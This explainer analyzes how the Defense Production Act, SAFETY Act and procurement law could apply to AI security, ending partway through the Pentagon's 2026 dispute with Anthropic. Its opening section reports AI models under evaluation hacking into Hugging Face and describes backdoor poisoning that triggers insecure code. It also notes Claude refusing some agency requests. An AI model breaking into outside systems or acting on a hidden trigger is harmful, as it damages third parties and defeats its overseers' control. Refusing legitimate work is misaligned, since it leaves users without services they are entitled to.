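# Using the Defense Production Act, the SAFETY Act and related laws for AI security

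## What are these laws, and why are they applied to AI?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the President direct, fund and gather information from private industry for national defense. The SAFETY Act of 2002 deals with liability for anti-terrorism technology. Congress passed both to address other dangers, but the country has no general law on the security of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so officials and scholars now look to these two acts and a few related statutes on secrecy and procurement.

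### What AI security covers

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, and protecting the public from the misuse or failure of those systems.

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers a trained AI model consists of. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. An employee could, for example, carry the weights of an unreleased model out of the building on a drive. In a less dramatic case, Justice Department prosecutors won a jury conviction in January 2026 against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for economic espionage and for stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology. A federal judge in California later found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and acquitted Ding of the espionage charges, but upheld the theft conviction, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal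 After IP Theft Trial*.

Outsiders can also gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. Fortune (2026) described how a handful of users in a private Discord chat reportedly accessed Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had called too dangerous to release. One of them was a contractor for the company. Such access is less harmful than the loss of the weights, because a developer can cut off access but cannot retrieve a copy.

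Attackers can misuse an AI model without breaking into it. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found state-backed and profit-seeking attackers using generative AI to scout targets, write phishing messages and develop malware, according to ThreatCluster's *Rise in AI Model Theft and Misuse by Threat Actors*. The group also reported more attempts to extract a model's logic and rebuild it elsewhere, which falls between misuse and theft.

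A saboteur would damage the model without taking it. They might secretly add doctored examples to the training data so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a chosen phrase.

An AI system can also do harm without an attacker directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was evaluating had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

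### Why officials reach for old statutes

*Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the renewed calls for regulation that the Hugging Face break-in prompted. Congress has still passed no general law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and the administration has shown little interest in one. When the administration announced an executive order and an accord with industry that September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

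The government can apply an existing statute without a new vote, using regulations and offices already in place. In January 2024, while still considering legislation, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report the results of their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Two years later, the Pentagon raised the Act in an ultimatum to Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had considered using the Act to pressure the chip designer Nvidia, according to Dobler (2026, *Pentagon soll erwogen haben, Nvidia mit dem Defense Production Act zu Huangs*).

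The drawback of using the DPA for AI security is that Congress designed it to get scarce goods to the right customer sooner, and worries about AI are seldom about late delivery. An order that puts the military first in a company's queue does not, by itself, make the company guard its model weights any better.

### The Defense Production Act since 1950

The DPA became law on September 8, 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Its model was the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, according to Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*. The original text, U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), has seven titles:

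- Title I: priority for defense orders, and the allocation of materials and facilities
- Title II: the taking of private property for defense
- Title III: financial help for companies to expand production
- Title IV: limits on prices and wages
- Title V: ways to resolve labor disputes
- Title VI: curbs on consumer and real estate lending
- Title VII: definitions and other general provisions

Congress wrote these titles to run a war economy and let Titles II, IV, V and VI lapse after the war, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony by a Congressional Research Service analyst. The Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) dates the end of significant powers to 1953. The price and wage title stayed in the code without effect until Congress repealed it in 2009 (U.S. Code, *Price and Wage Stabilization*, 2014). The loss of Title II matters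 most for AI. It let the government take property, and officials can no longer use it to seize a company's model weights.

Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act are still in force. Title I lets the President require a company to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. A contract or purchase order with this priority is called a rated order. Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, which means controlling how they reach different users and on what conditions. Both powers extend as far as the President deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense."

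Title III lets the government support domestic producers through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Title VII contains miscellaneous provisions, including the Act's definitions and the power to obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. It provides for voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate under government sponsorship and gain a defense against antitrust claims. It also contains the legal basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the sunset clause, under which most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

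Use of these powers has risen and fallen. Levin finds no sign of any Title III actions between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, then four active Defense Department projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Title I has been used more steadily because the military routinely attaches priority ratings to its purchases. Cecire estimates about 300,000 rated orders a year. Most people have heard only of the exceptions to this routine military use. The Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 rated orders and contracts after the hurricanes of 2017, and in April 2020 the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* describes uses ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula.

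### What counts as national defense

Baby formula qualifies under the Defense Production Act because the law defines "national defense" broadly. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, starts with "programs for military and energy production or construction." It also covers military and infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity." A second sentence adds emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster law and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration."

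Congress has broadened the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" several times. In 1953 it added construction, stockpiling and military aid abroad. It later added space (1970), emergency preparedness (1994), the protection of critical infrastructure (2003) and homeland security (2009).

The Defense Production Act can apply to AI in several ways, the broadest of which is through military programs. If the armed forces buy access to a model, the purchase supports a military program, and the Act defines "services" to include any effort that a national defense program needs. The President may also designate any technology as "critical" on the ground that it is essential to the national defense, which is the definition's only test. Developing or using items that employ that technology then also counts as a service, and this is probably broad enough to cover cloud computing and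 security engineering.

Critical infrastructure is the more interesting category because it extends beyond the military. The definition covers systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based," whose degradation or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. A power grid plainly qualifies, so a program to defend the grid against hackers using AI would too. Whether an AI developer's own data center qualifies depends on how much the country has come to rely on it. The wording fits sabotage better than theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original running and doesn't degrade or destroy anything. To justify a program against theft, an official would first have to show that the system is vital under the statutory test, and then argue that keeping thieves out is part of protecting it.

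The DPA defines homeland security narrowly, as preventing terrorist attacks, reducing vulnerability to them, limiting their damage and recovering from them. A program to stop terrorists from using an AI model to plan an attack would fit this definition. A program against ordinary fraud would need another basis, and a chatbot's bad advice to a consumer has no obvious place in the definition.

Presidents have interpreted the Act broadly. In February 2026 the White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026) declared that glyphosate-based herbicides, a common kind of weedkiller, meet the criteria of section 101(b). That section is supposed to limit when the government can control the distribution of a material in the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President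 must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. If these herbicides meet the criteria, a data center that serves the military surely could too.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that the law has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." Cecire is less concerned and sees broad civilian use as arguably closer to the Act's aim in 1950, which was to mobilize the whole economy. The history partly supports both. The definition has expanded, but Congress, not the presidents who use it, wrote the additions. The herbicide order is better evidence for Grabow because the stretch is in the president's finding,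 not in the statute, though a court need not share the president's reading.

### Who holds the powers

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives its powers to the President, who has delegated most of them, mainly through *Executive Order 13603* (2012), signed by President Obama. The law firm Covington (2026) describes the order as the government's "longstanding operating manual" for the DPA.

The manual requires two decisions for an order under Title I. First, a cabinet secretary must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense decides for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others. Second, the department in charge of the resource must make its Title I authority available. The executive order assigns food to the Department of Agriculture,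 health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transportation to Transportation, energy to Energy, water to Defense, and "all other materials, services, and facilities" to Commerce. It doesn't list AI separately, so chips, cloud computing and models fall to Commerce.

If the government wanted priority delivery of security hardware for the computers that run the power grid, Homeland Security could determine that the program counts as critical infrastructure protection, and the priority rating would then be issued under Commerce's rules. If the hardware were for a military network, the Pentagon would make the determination itself. Commerce can authorize other agencies to place ratings on their own contracts, which is how the military places so many each year. Nobody has to declare an emergency first, because the order directs departments to write rules for "both emergency and non-emergency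 conditions." To control the general civilian market, however, a department must get the President's approval of its finding.

The order delegates the remaining powers more broadly. Any agency that buys for the national defense can use the loan and purchase powers of Title III, within the statute's limits. Officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry before issuing a subpoena.

President Trump amended the order twice in 2026, both times over energy. In March, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) let the Secretary of Energy use certain powers over domestic energy supplies independently of Commerce. It also clarified that, for the energy emergency declared in 2025, agency heads can use powers already delegated to them without asking the President first. In September, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under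 the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the Secretary of the Interior a parallel share of the energy powers. Disputes between Interior and Energy over energy now go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, and also to the National Security Council if they involve military operations or defense infrastructure. Neither amendment changes the residual share of powers that Commerce holds. The amendments affect AI mainly through electricity, which data centers need in large amounts.

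A presidential memorandum of June 11, 2026, may matter more to AI companies. In *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (Federal Register, 2026), the President finds that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" and delegates authority over voluntary agreements to the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense.

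### The SAFETY Act and the other levers

The SAFETY Act limits a seller's liability after an act of terrorism if the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed and approved the seller's anti-terrorism product or service. There are two levels of approval. Designation caps the liability, and certification also gives the seller a presumed defense to the claim itself.

A government that wants to keep research secret can use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which covers patent applications, or export control law. If it wants to stop buying from a company it distrusts, procurement law lets an agency make a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that allows it to exclude a supplier on security grounds. The Defense Production Act and the SAFETY Act are of little use for either purpose.

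| What the government may want | Where the power lies | What the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | DPA, Title I | Put defense work ahead of a company's other contracts; allocate materials, services and facilities |
| Information | DPA, Title VII (section 705) | Obtain information from companies by regulation or subpoena |
| Money | DPA, Title III | Make loans, guarantee them, buy products or pay subsidies |
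| Cooperation among rivals | DPA, Title VII (section 708) | Sponsor voluntary agreements that carry an antitrust defense |
| Liability protection | SAFETY Act | Cap or defeat claims against sellers of approved technology after an act of terrorism |
| Secrecy | Invention Secrecy Act; export control law | Forbid disclosure of an invention; require a license to send technology abroad |
| Exclusion | Procurement law | Shut a supplier out of government contracts as a supply-chain risk |

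## Can the government order an AI company to supply or secure its systems?

The government can order an AI company to serve it ahead of other customers if the company already sells what the government wants. The government has a weaker case for making the company build something new, and an even weaker case for making it guard its model weights or stop training a model. All these claims would rest on Title I of the Defense Production Act, mostly on a single sentence in section 101.

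### The powers in section 101

That sentence, section 101(a), is codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), under *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the President put defense contracts first and, to assure that priority, require any person "he finds to be capable" of the work to accept one. The President may also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

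Section 101 excludes contracts of employment. The Pentagon could use it to order services from a security firm, but not to make one of the firm's engineers work for the Pentagon.

Most of what an AI company works with fits the definitions in section 702 of the Act. "Facilities" covers almost any building other than a farm, a place of worship or a private home, so it includes data centers. "Materials" covers components and products, such as chips, along with technical information ancillary to their use. A model that customers reach over the internet is most naturally a service, and Congress added services to the allocation power only in 1991. Model weights could count as a product or as technical information, and the definition doesn't settle which.

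In 1953 Congress kept these powers for defense production but largely ended their use in the civilian market. Section 101(b), the basis for the herbicide order, contains what remains of the civilian power. The President may control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause "appreciable hardship."

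The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on general distribution. An order for one batch of servers isn't such a control, so it doesn't need the findings.

The safeguard also has a gap. Section 101(b) mentions only materials, because Congress added services to section 101(a) in 1991 but not to section 101(b). Officials could therefore argue that they may ration cloud computing or access to a model without making the findings. A company could reply that computing depends on chips, which are materials, and that the definition of materials includes ancillary services. In his pandemic order of March 2020, President Trump avoided the problem by making the findings for "health and medical resources" as a whole, then letting the health secretary control the distribution of those materials, "including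 applicable services."

### How a rated order works

Officials usually apply section 101 through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules (15 CFR part 700). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system.

Only certain agencies can place a rated order, and only for a program that the responsible cabinet secretary has approved. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* calls them delegate agencies. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, lists four: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. These agencies and Commerce can also place rated orders on behalf of others, so an AI testing office without its own authority would need one of them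 to place the order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce (DOC) Step-by-Step Guide* (2025) lists four things that a rated order must contain:

- a priority rating, made up of the letters DO or DX and a symbol for the program
- a required delivery date
- a signature
- a statement that this is a rated order "certified for national defense use"

If any of them is missing, the order is unrated. A company that treats it as rated anyway has no protection against claims from customers whose orders it displaces.

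According to Baker, the Pentagon reserves DX, the higher rating, for the "highest national defense urgency," and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve it. DX orders take priority over DO orders, which take priority over ordinary commercial work. Orders with the same rating have equal priority.

The company must accept or reject the order in writing within 15 working days for a DO rating and 10 for a DX rating. An agency preparing for or responding to an emergency can set a shorter deadline, but not below the minimum in the rules, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). Once the company accepts, it must rearrange its schedule to meet the delivery date. If it needs parts from American suppliers, it must put the same rating on its orders to them, and they must do the same with their own suppliers. A rated order for servers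 can therefore lead to a rated order for a cable maker that has never dealt with the government.

The rules have no force outside the United States. A server maker in Texas can't use its rating to make a chip factory in Taiwan fill its order first. This is a serious limit because the industry gets many of its best chips from abroad.

A House bill would confine these powers to declared emergencies, which current law does not require.

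### Grounds for refusal

A company must accept "every rated order received" unless an exception applies, according to section 700.13 as given in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. The exceptions are important for AI companies because many of their systems are unreleased or have restrictions on use.

| The company's reason | Effect under section 700.13 |
|---|---|
| Commercial customers have already booked the capacity | It must still accept |
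| It cannot deliver by the required date | It must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet |
| The buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment | It may reject |
| It does not supply the item or perform the service | It may reject |
| It makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years | It may reject |

A company that rejects an order on one of the optional grounds must treat all its customers alike. It also cannot charge more or impose different terms for a rated order than for a comparable commercial one.

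Frontier developers commonly forbid customers to use their models for purposes such as hacking. A developer that imposes the same restrictions on everyone can argue that they are among its regular terms of sale, and that it may refuse a buyer who won't accept them. The government can reply that this exception concerns commercial terms like payment and delivery, and that a steel supplier doesn't get to choose which tanks the army builds. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised this question.

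Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the optional grounds apply only by default, because the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. A company that relies on one of them could win the argument and soon afterward receive a contrary direction from Commerce. It would then have to argue that the Act itself doesn't allow the order.

### Penalties and legal protection

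Willfully disobeying an order is a crime under section 103, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a company that spends billions on computing, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. Under section 706, the government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and it doesn't have to post a bond.

A company that objects to an order can ask Commerce for an exception and then appeal, under the procedures in the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, expects an AI company facing a contested order to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it. That seems right, because a company that refused to comply would risk prosecution while relying on a reading of the Act that the courts have barely tested.

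If a cloud company postpones a bank's work to fill a rated order, the bank might sue for breach of contract. Section 707 protects the company from "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid, so the company doesn't have to judge whether the order is legal before obeying it.

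Baker reads section 707 as covering contract claims but not tort claims, in which people sue over injuries. The section doesn't mention torts, and Baker thinks courts would want an express statement before letting it displace state law. That reading may be too cautious, because "any act or failure to act" is broad and nothing in the section limits the protection to contracts. Even if the section does cover torts, a developer would have to show that the injury resulted from its compliance. If a model supplied under a rated order gave a hospital a wrong dosage because of a flaw it already had, the developer would struggle to show this.

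Baker also doubts that the Act lets companies ignore other laws. Congress usually includes the phrase "notwithstanding any other law" in a statute meant to override others, and section 101(a) has no such language. A data center running at full capacity to fill a rated order would probably still have to comply with the legal limits on its diesel generators.

Price is less of a worry for companies. Section 104 prohibits wage and price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution, and Baker finds nothing in the Act that forces a company to sell below fair market value. But fair value is hard to determine in an emergency, when everyone wants the same thing.

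### Products the company does not sell

Baker thinks section 101 clearly lets the government prioritize an existing contract, but finds it less clear whether a company must accept a new one, especially for something it doesn't ordinarily make, such as a version of a model it has never offered to anyone.

The text supports both readings. The power over "performance under" contracts suggests that a contract must already exist. The later power to require "acceptance and performance" suggests that no existing contract is needed, unless it covers only new orders under an old contract. According to Baker, FEMA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, seem to take the broader view on their websites that companies must accept new contracts, including for products they don't ordinarily make. President Obama's executive order on the DPA also supports the broader view, since it delegates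 the power to require "acceptance and priority performance."

The agencies have the better argument about new contracts. A company has already accepted its existing contracts, so a power to require acceptance would add little if it covered only those. Levin also reads the Act as requiring companies to accept priority contracts, with "practical exemptions" in the regulations.

It is less clear whether the government can order a company to supply a kind of product it has not sold before. The agencies can point to the word "capable," which tests what the company could do, regardless of its past sales. But section 101 allows the government to compel acceptance of orders for the purpose of assuring priority. Priority means whose order comes first, which is a strange concept to apply to something nobody makes. Commerce's exception for items "not supplied" fits this narrower reading, though the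 department is free to override the exception, which fits the broader one.

Rozenshtein leans toward the narrower reading and cites Baker in support. But Baker thinks the language can be read either way, and that Congress should say so clearly if it means to grant the power.

The pandemic did not settle the matter. General Motors and Ford, which don't ordinarily make ventilators, made them in partnership with companies that do. Merck produced Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under license. Baker concludes that officials dealt with the issue case by case, and notes that the Act has produced little litigation. Most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

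For AI, the argument depends on what counts as the same product. Faster access to a model on sale to the public is an existing service. So is a copy adapted to the army's documents, if the developer sells that kind of adaptation to other customers. A model retrained to drop its safety training looks much more like a new product, as Rozenshtein argues. The government could respond that the Act defines services to include any effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, which arguably covers retraining. But even if retraining is a service, the definition doesn't establish that the government can demand a service the developer has never performed for a customer.

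### An example: computing time for a cyberattack test

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants to test whether a new AI model could break into water utilities' control systems. The test requires 2,000 AI chips for three weeks, but the cloud company that owns the chips has sold all the time on them to commercial customers.

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that the testing program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Protecting water systems counts as critical infrastructure protection, so this should be easy.
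2. The department sends the cloud company an order with a DO rating, the program's symbol, a start date, a signature and the certification statement.
3. The company has 15 working days to answer. Its commercial bookings are no excuse. If the Air Force already has the chips under a DO order of its own, the company must reject the requested date and offer the earliest one it can meet.
4. The company postpones its commercial customers and charges the department what it would charge for a comparable job. Section 707 protects it if those customers sue.
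5. If the company needs more networking equipment for the test, it places DO orders with its American suppliers.

In 2021, Baker anticipated this sort of use and suggested that the government might give itself priority for cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis. Cloud companies already rent out chips, so this use fits the statute's text.

Getting the model could be harder. If the developer sells access to it, the department can place a second rated order for that access. But the developer's terms may forbid customers from attempting break-ins, and the testers may want a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse. They may also want to test it before release, when the developer has not yet sold it to anyone. The developer could then invoke one of the optional grounds for refusal, and Commerce would have to decide whether to override the refusal.

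A test for biological weapons would raise a further problem under Section 104, which bars the use of Title I to make a private person assist in chemical or biological warfare capabilities "in any way" unless the President or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. A defensive test is arguably not the kind of assistance Congress had in mind, but a careful lawyer would still get the authorization.

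Even if everything goes smoothly, the department has bought only a test. If the test shows that the model is very good at hacking, the rated order gives the department no power to stop the developer from releasing it.

### Allocation

A rated order puts the government at the front of one company's queue, while allocation lets it control how a whole supply reaches its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) treats allocation as a fallback for when priority ratings would not be enough.

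Under section 700.33 of the rules, an allocation order can take several forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much a person may use. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from an action, and can require it to reduce or stop production of an item.

In 2021, Baker wrote that he believed the government had not used the allocation clause since the Korean War, except to earmark civilian aircraft for military emergencies. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a more recent use.

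A plainer example began on July 30, 2026, when the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026) made both section 101(b) findings for critical minerals recoverable from waste. A week later Commerce published a directive covering shredded battery scrap, known as black mass, and tungsten waste. For a year from August 27, sellers must allocate all their monthly sales of these materials to American buyers, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). Exporters need a separate authorization in addition to any export license. Companies can ask for exceptions, and Commerce has invited comments on adding other materials, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains.

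The scrap order matters for AI because the government used the DPA to decide which private customers the sellers could have, even though it wasn't buying the scrap itself. It could try the same with AI chips. If war cut off supplies from Taiwan, the President could plausibly find that advanced chips were scarce and essential, and that the military couldn't get enough of them by ordinary means. Commerce could then direct the remaining stock to military and infrastructure users, and cloud companies might have to set aside part of their capacity. Baker thinks the allocation power is suited to emergencies of that kind, such as war or a decisive AI breakthrough by another country.

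### Could Title I protect model weights?

Officials would find it harder to justify using Title I for poor security at an AI company than for a chip shortage, because poor security is not a supply problem.

The government could write security requirements into a purchase. If the military buys access to a model, it can ask for servers with strict controls on who may log in. A rated order gives the military priority over other customers if the developer already sells such a service, but a developer that doesn't offer the service can reject the order on that ground. Even if the developer accepts, the contract would cover only the copy of the weights that serves the military, and a thief could take another copy from the developer's research computers.

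Title I is more useful when the developer wants help. Levin notes that the government can give priority to a contract between two private parties. If Homeland Security approved a program to protect AI data centers as critical infrastructure, the department could let a developer use a priority rating to get security hardware ahead of other buyers. This would not make an unwilling company improve its security, but it would help one that has decided to do so and faces a six-month wait for equipment.

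An ambitious official might use the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation clause to impose security requirements. The Commerce Department would allocate advanced chips among AI developers and require every recipient to store its model weights under specified protections. The clause does not expressly limit the conditions, and developers need new chips badly enough to accept many of them.

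Section 101(b) is an obstacle because the President would have to find that the government couldn't otherwise meet defense requirements for the chips themselves, and the theft of weights from a private company doesn't leave the Pentagon with fewer chips. If chips were short for some other reason, the President could make the finding honestly, but the security condition would have little to do with the shortage. Officials could avoid the findings by allocating the developer's data center instead, since section 101(b) doesn't cover facilities. But a judge might well see allocating a building to the company that already occupies it, just to attach a condition, as disguised regulation.

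### Could Title I stop a training run?

The government could delay a training run more or less by accident. Many developers rent their computing, and a large enough DX order to their cloud company would delay their work along with other customers'. But the government would have to want the computing for a defense program and pay for it. The developer could also move the run to another cloud company, or to a data center abroad that the rules don't cover. If it trained on its own machines and had never rented them out, it could try to reject the order under the exception for things a company makes only for its own use.

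A direct order to stop would have to be an allocation. The government could first cite the Commerce rules, which let a directive stop production. It could also argue that assigning a data center to every use except one dangerous training run is a way of allocating it. If the worry were a model that could assist terrorists, the government could also cite the Act's statement of policy, which supports using these powers to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks.

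The developer would reply that allocating something means sharing it out. The same statement of policy describes diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes" when the government can't meet defense needs in time by other means. If the government stops a factory from making cars, the steel can go into tanks, but halting a training run would leave the data center idle, with no defense program to use it. The rule on directives doesn't solve this problem, because Commerce can't give itself more power by regulation than Congress gave the President.

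The developer's argument is stronger, at least where nobody else needs the computing power. Courts would probably want clearer authorization from Congress before accepting such a broad power, and a developer might object on free speech grounds. The government's position would be stronger in a computing shortage, when stopping one run would free chips for a military one.

Officials might never have to make their case in court. Baker observes that having a power available can give them enough leverage to get a result through consultation. A developer that also needs government contracts and export licenses might agree to tighten its security, or to pause a training run for a few weeks, before a court rules on what "allocate" means.

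## What happened when the Pentagon turned these laws on Anthropic?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but never did. Instead it excluded the company from its supply chain under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged the exclusions in separate courts. A federal judge in California struck one down in August, and a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. No judge has decided whether the Act would have given the Pentagon what it wanted.

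### Two restrictions in a contract

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin issued it after both sides had submitted their evidence. American defense and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

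Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026, these terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions on military systems, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

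In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans very much.

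The Pentagon cared mostly about who decides how the military can use AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Officials had 180 days to comply, according to Rozenshtein. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later told the court that the company had suggested officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. A military commander would understandably dislike that arrangement, even if nobody ever had to make the call.

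Two incidents added to the distrust. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Then, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* identifies the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any such concern and told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

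### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or it might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it.

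Axios reported a more ambitious version of the DPA threat, which a senior defense official described as forcing Anthropic to adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Another official acknowledged before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now." Claude was then the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

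At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither post invoked the DPA.

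### The same model without the restrictions

Hegseth's threat could have led to either of two orders, and the law treats them differently. The milder one would have required Anthropic to supply Claude unchanged but without the contractual restrictions. Rozenshtein, who analyzed both the day after the ultimatum and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks this was the more likely demand.

The government would argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. The model would have the same weights and abilities, and the Pentagon was already a customer, so Anthropic couldn't say it didn't supply the item. The evidence in the California case makes this argument stronger than it looked in February. Anthropic had no technical controls over Claude on military systems, so it could have complied without changing the model.

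Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. A drug company that licenses a medicine only for adults might make the same argument if the government ordered it to supply the medicine for infants. The chemical is identical, but the company has never sold it for infants and doesn't think it is safe for them.

Anthropic could also invoke the exception for buyers who won't meet a seller's regular terms of sale. The Pentagon had accepted these two restrictions for about two years, which makes them look fairly regular. The government could answer that terms a company rewrites for each big customer aren't regular, and that Anthropic had just offered to give up most of the others. Even if the exception applied, Commerce could override it.

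The government could also have attached its terms to an allocation instead of a rated order. Rozenshtein quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that neither side's case is "a slam dunk," but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favors the government.

The text of the allocation power probably favors the government, but the purpose of that power doesn't. Claude was not in short supply, so the Pentagon was not waiting behind other customers and there was nothing to ration. An order that changed only what a customer could do with a service, and not how the service was distributed, would not really allocate anything.

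Such an order would also have changed less than it seems. The military could technically already run the models it had in any way it liked, but it lacked permission. The order would have removed the risk of a breach of contract for the Pentagon and for the companies that host Claude on its behalf, and it would have secured the next model on the same terms.

### A retrained model

The other possible order would have required Anthropic to train a version of Claude without its built-in safeguards. This is closer to what the official described to Axios.

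The government could cite the word "capable" in section 101, the DPA's broad definition of services, and Anthropic's own practice. Anthropic already makes special models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, so it can hardly claim that it never adapts its models for the military.

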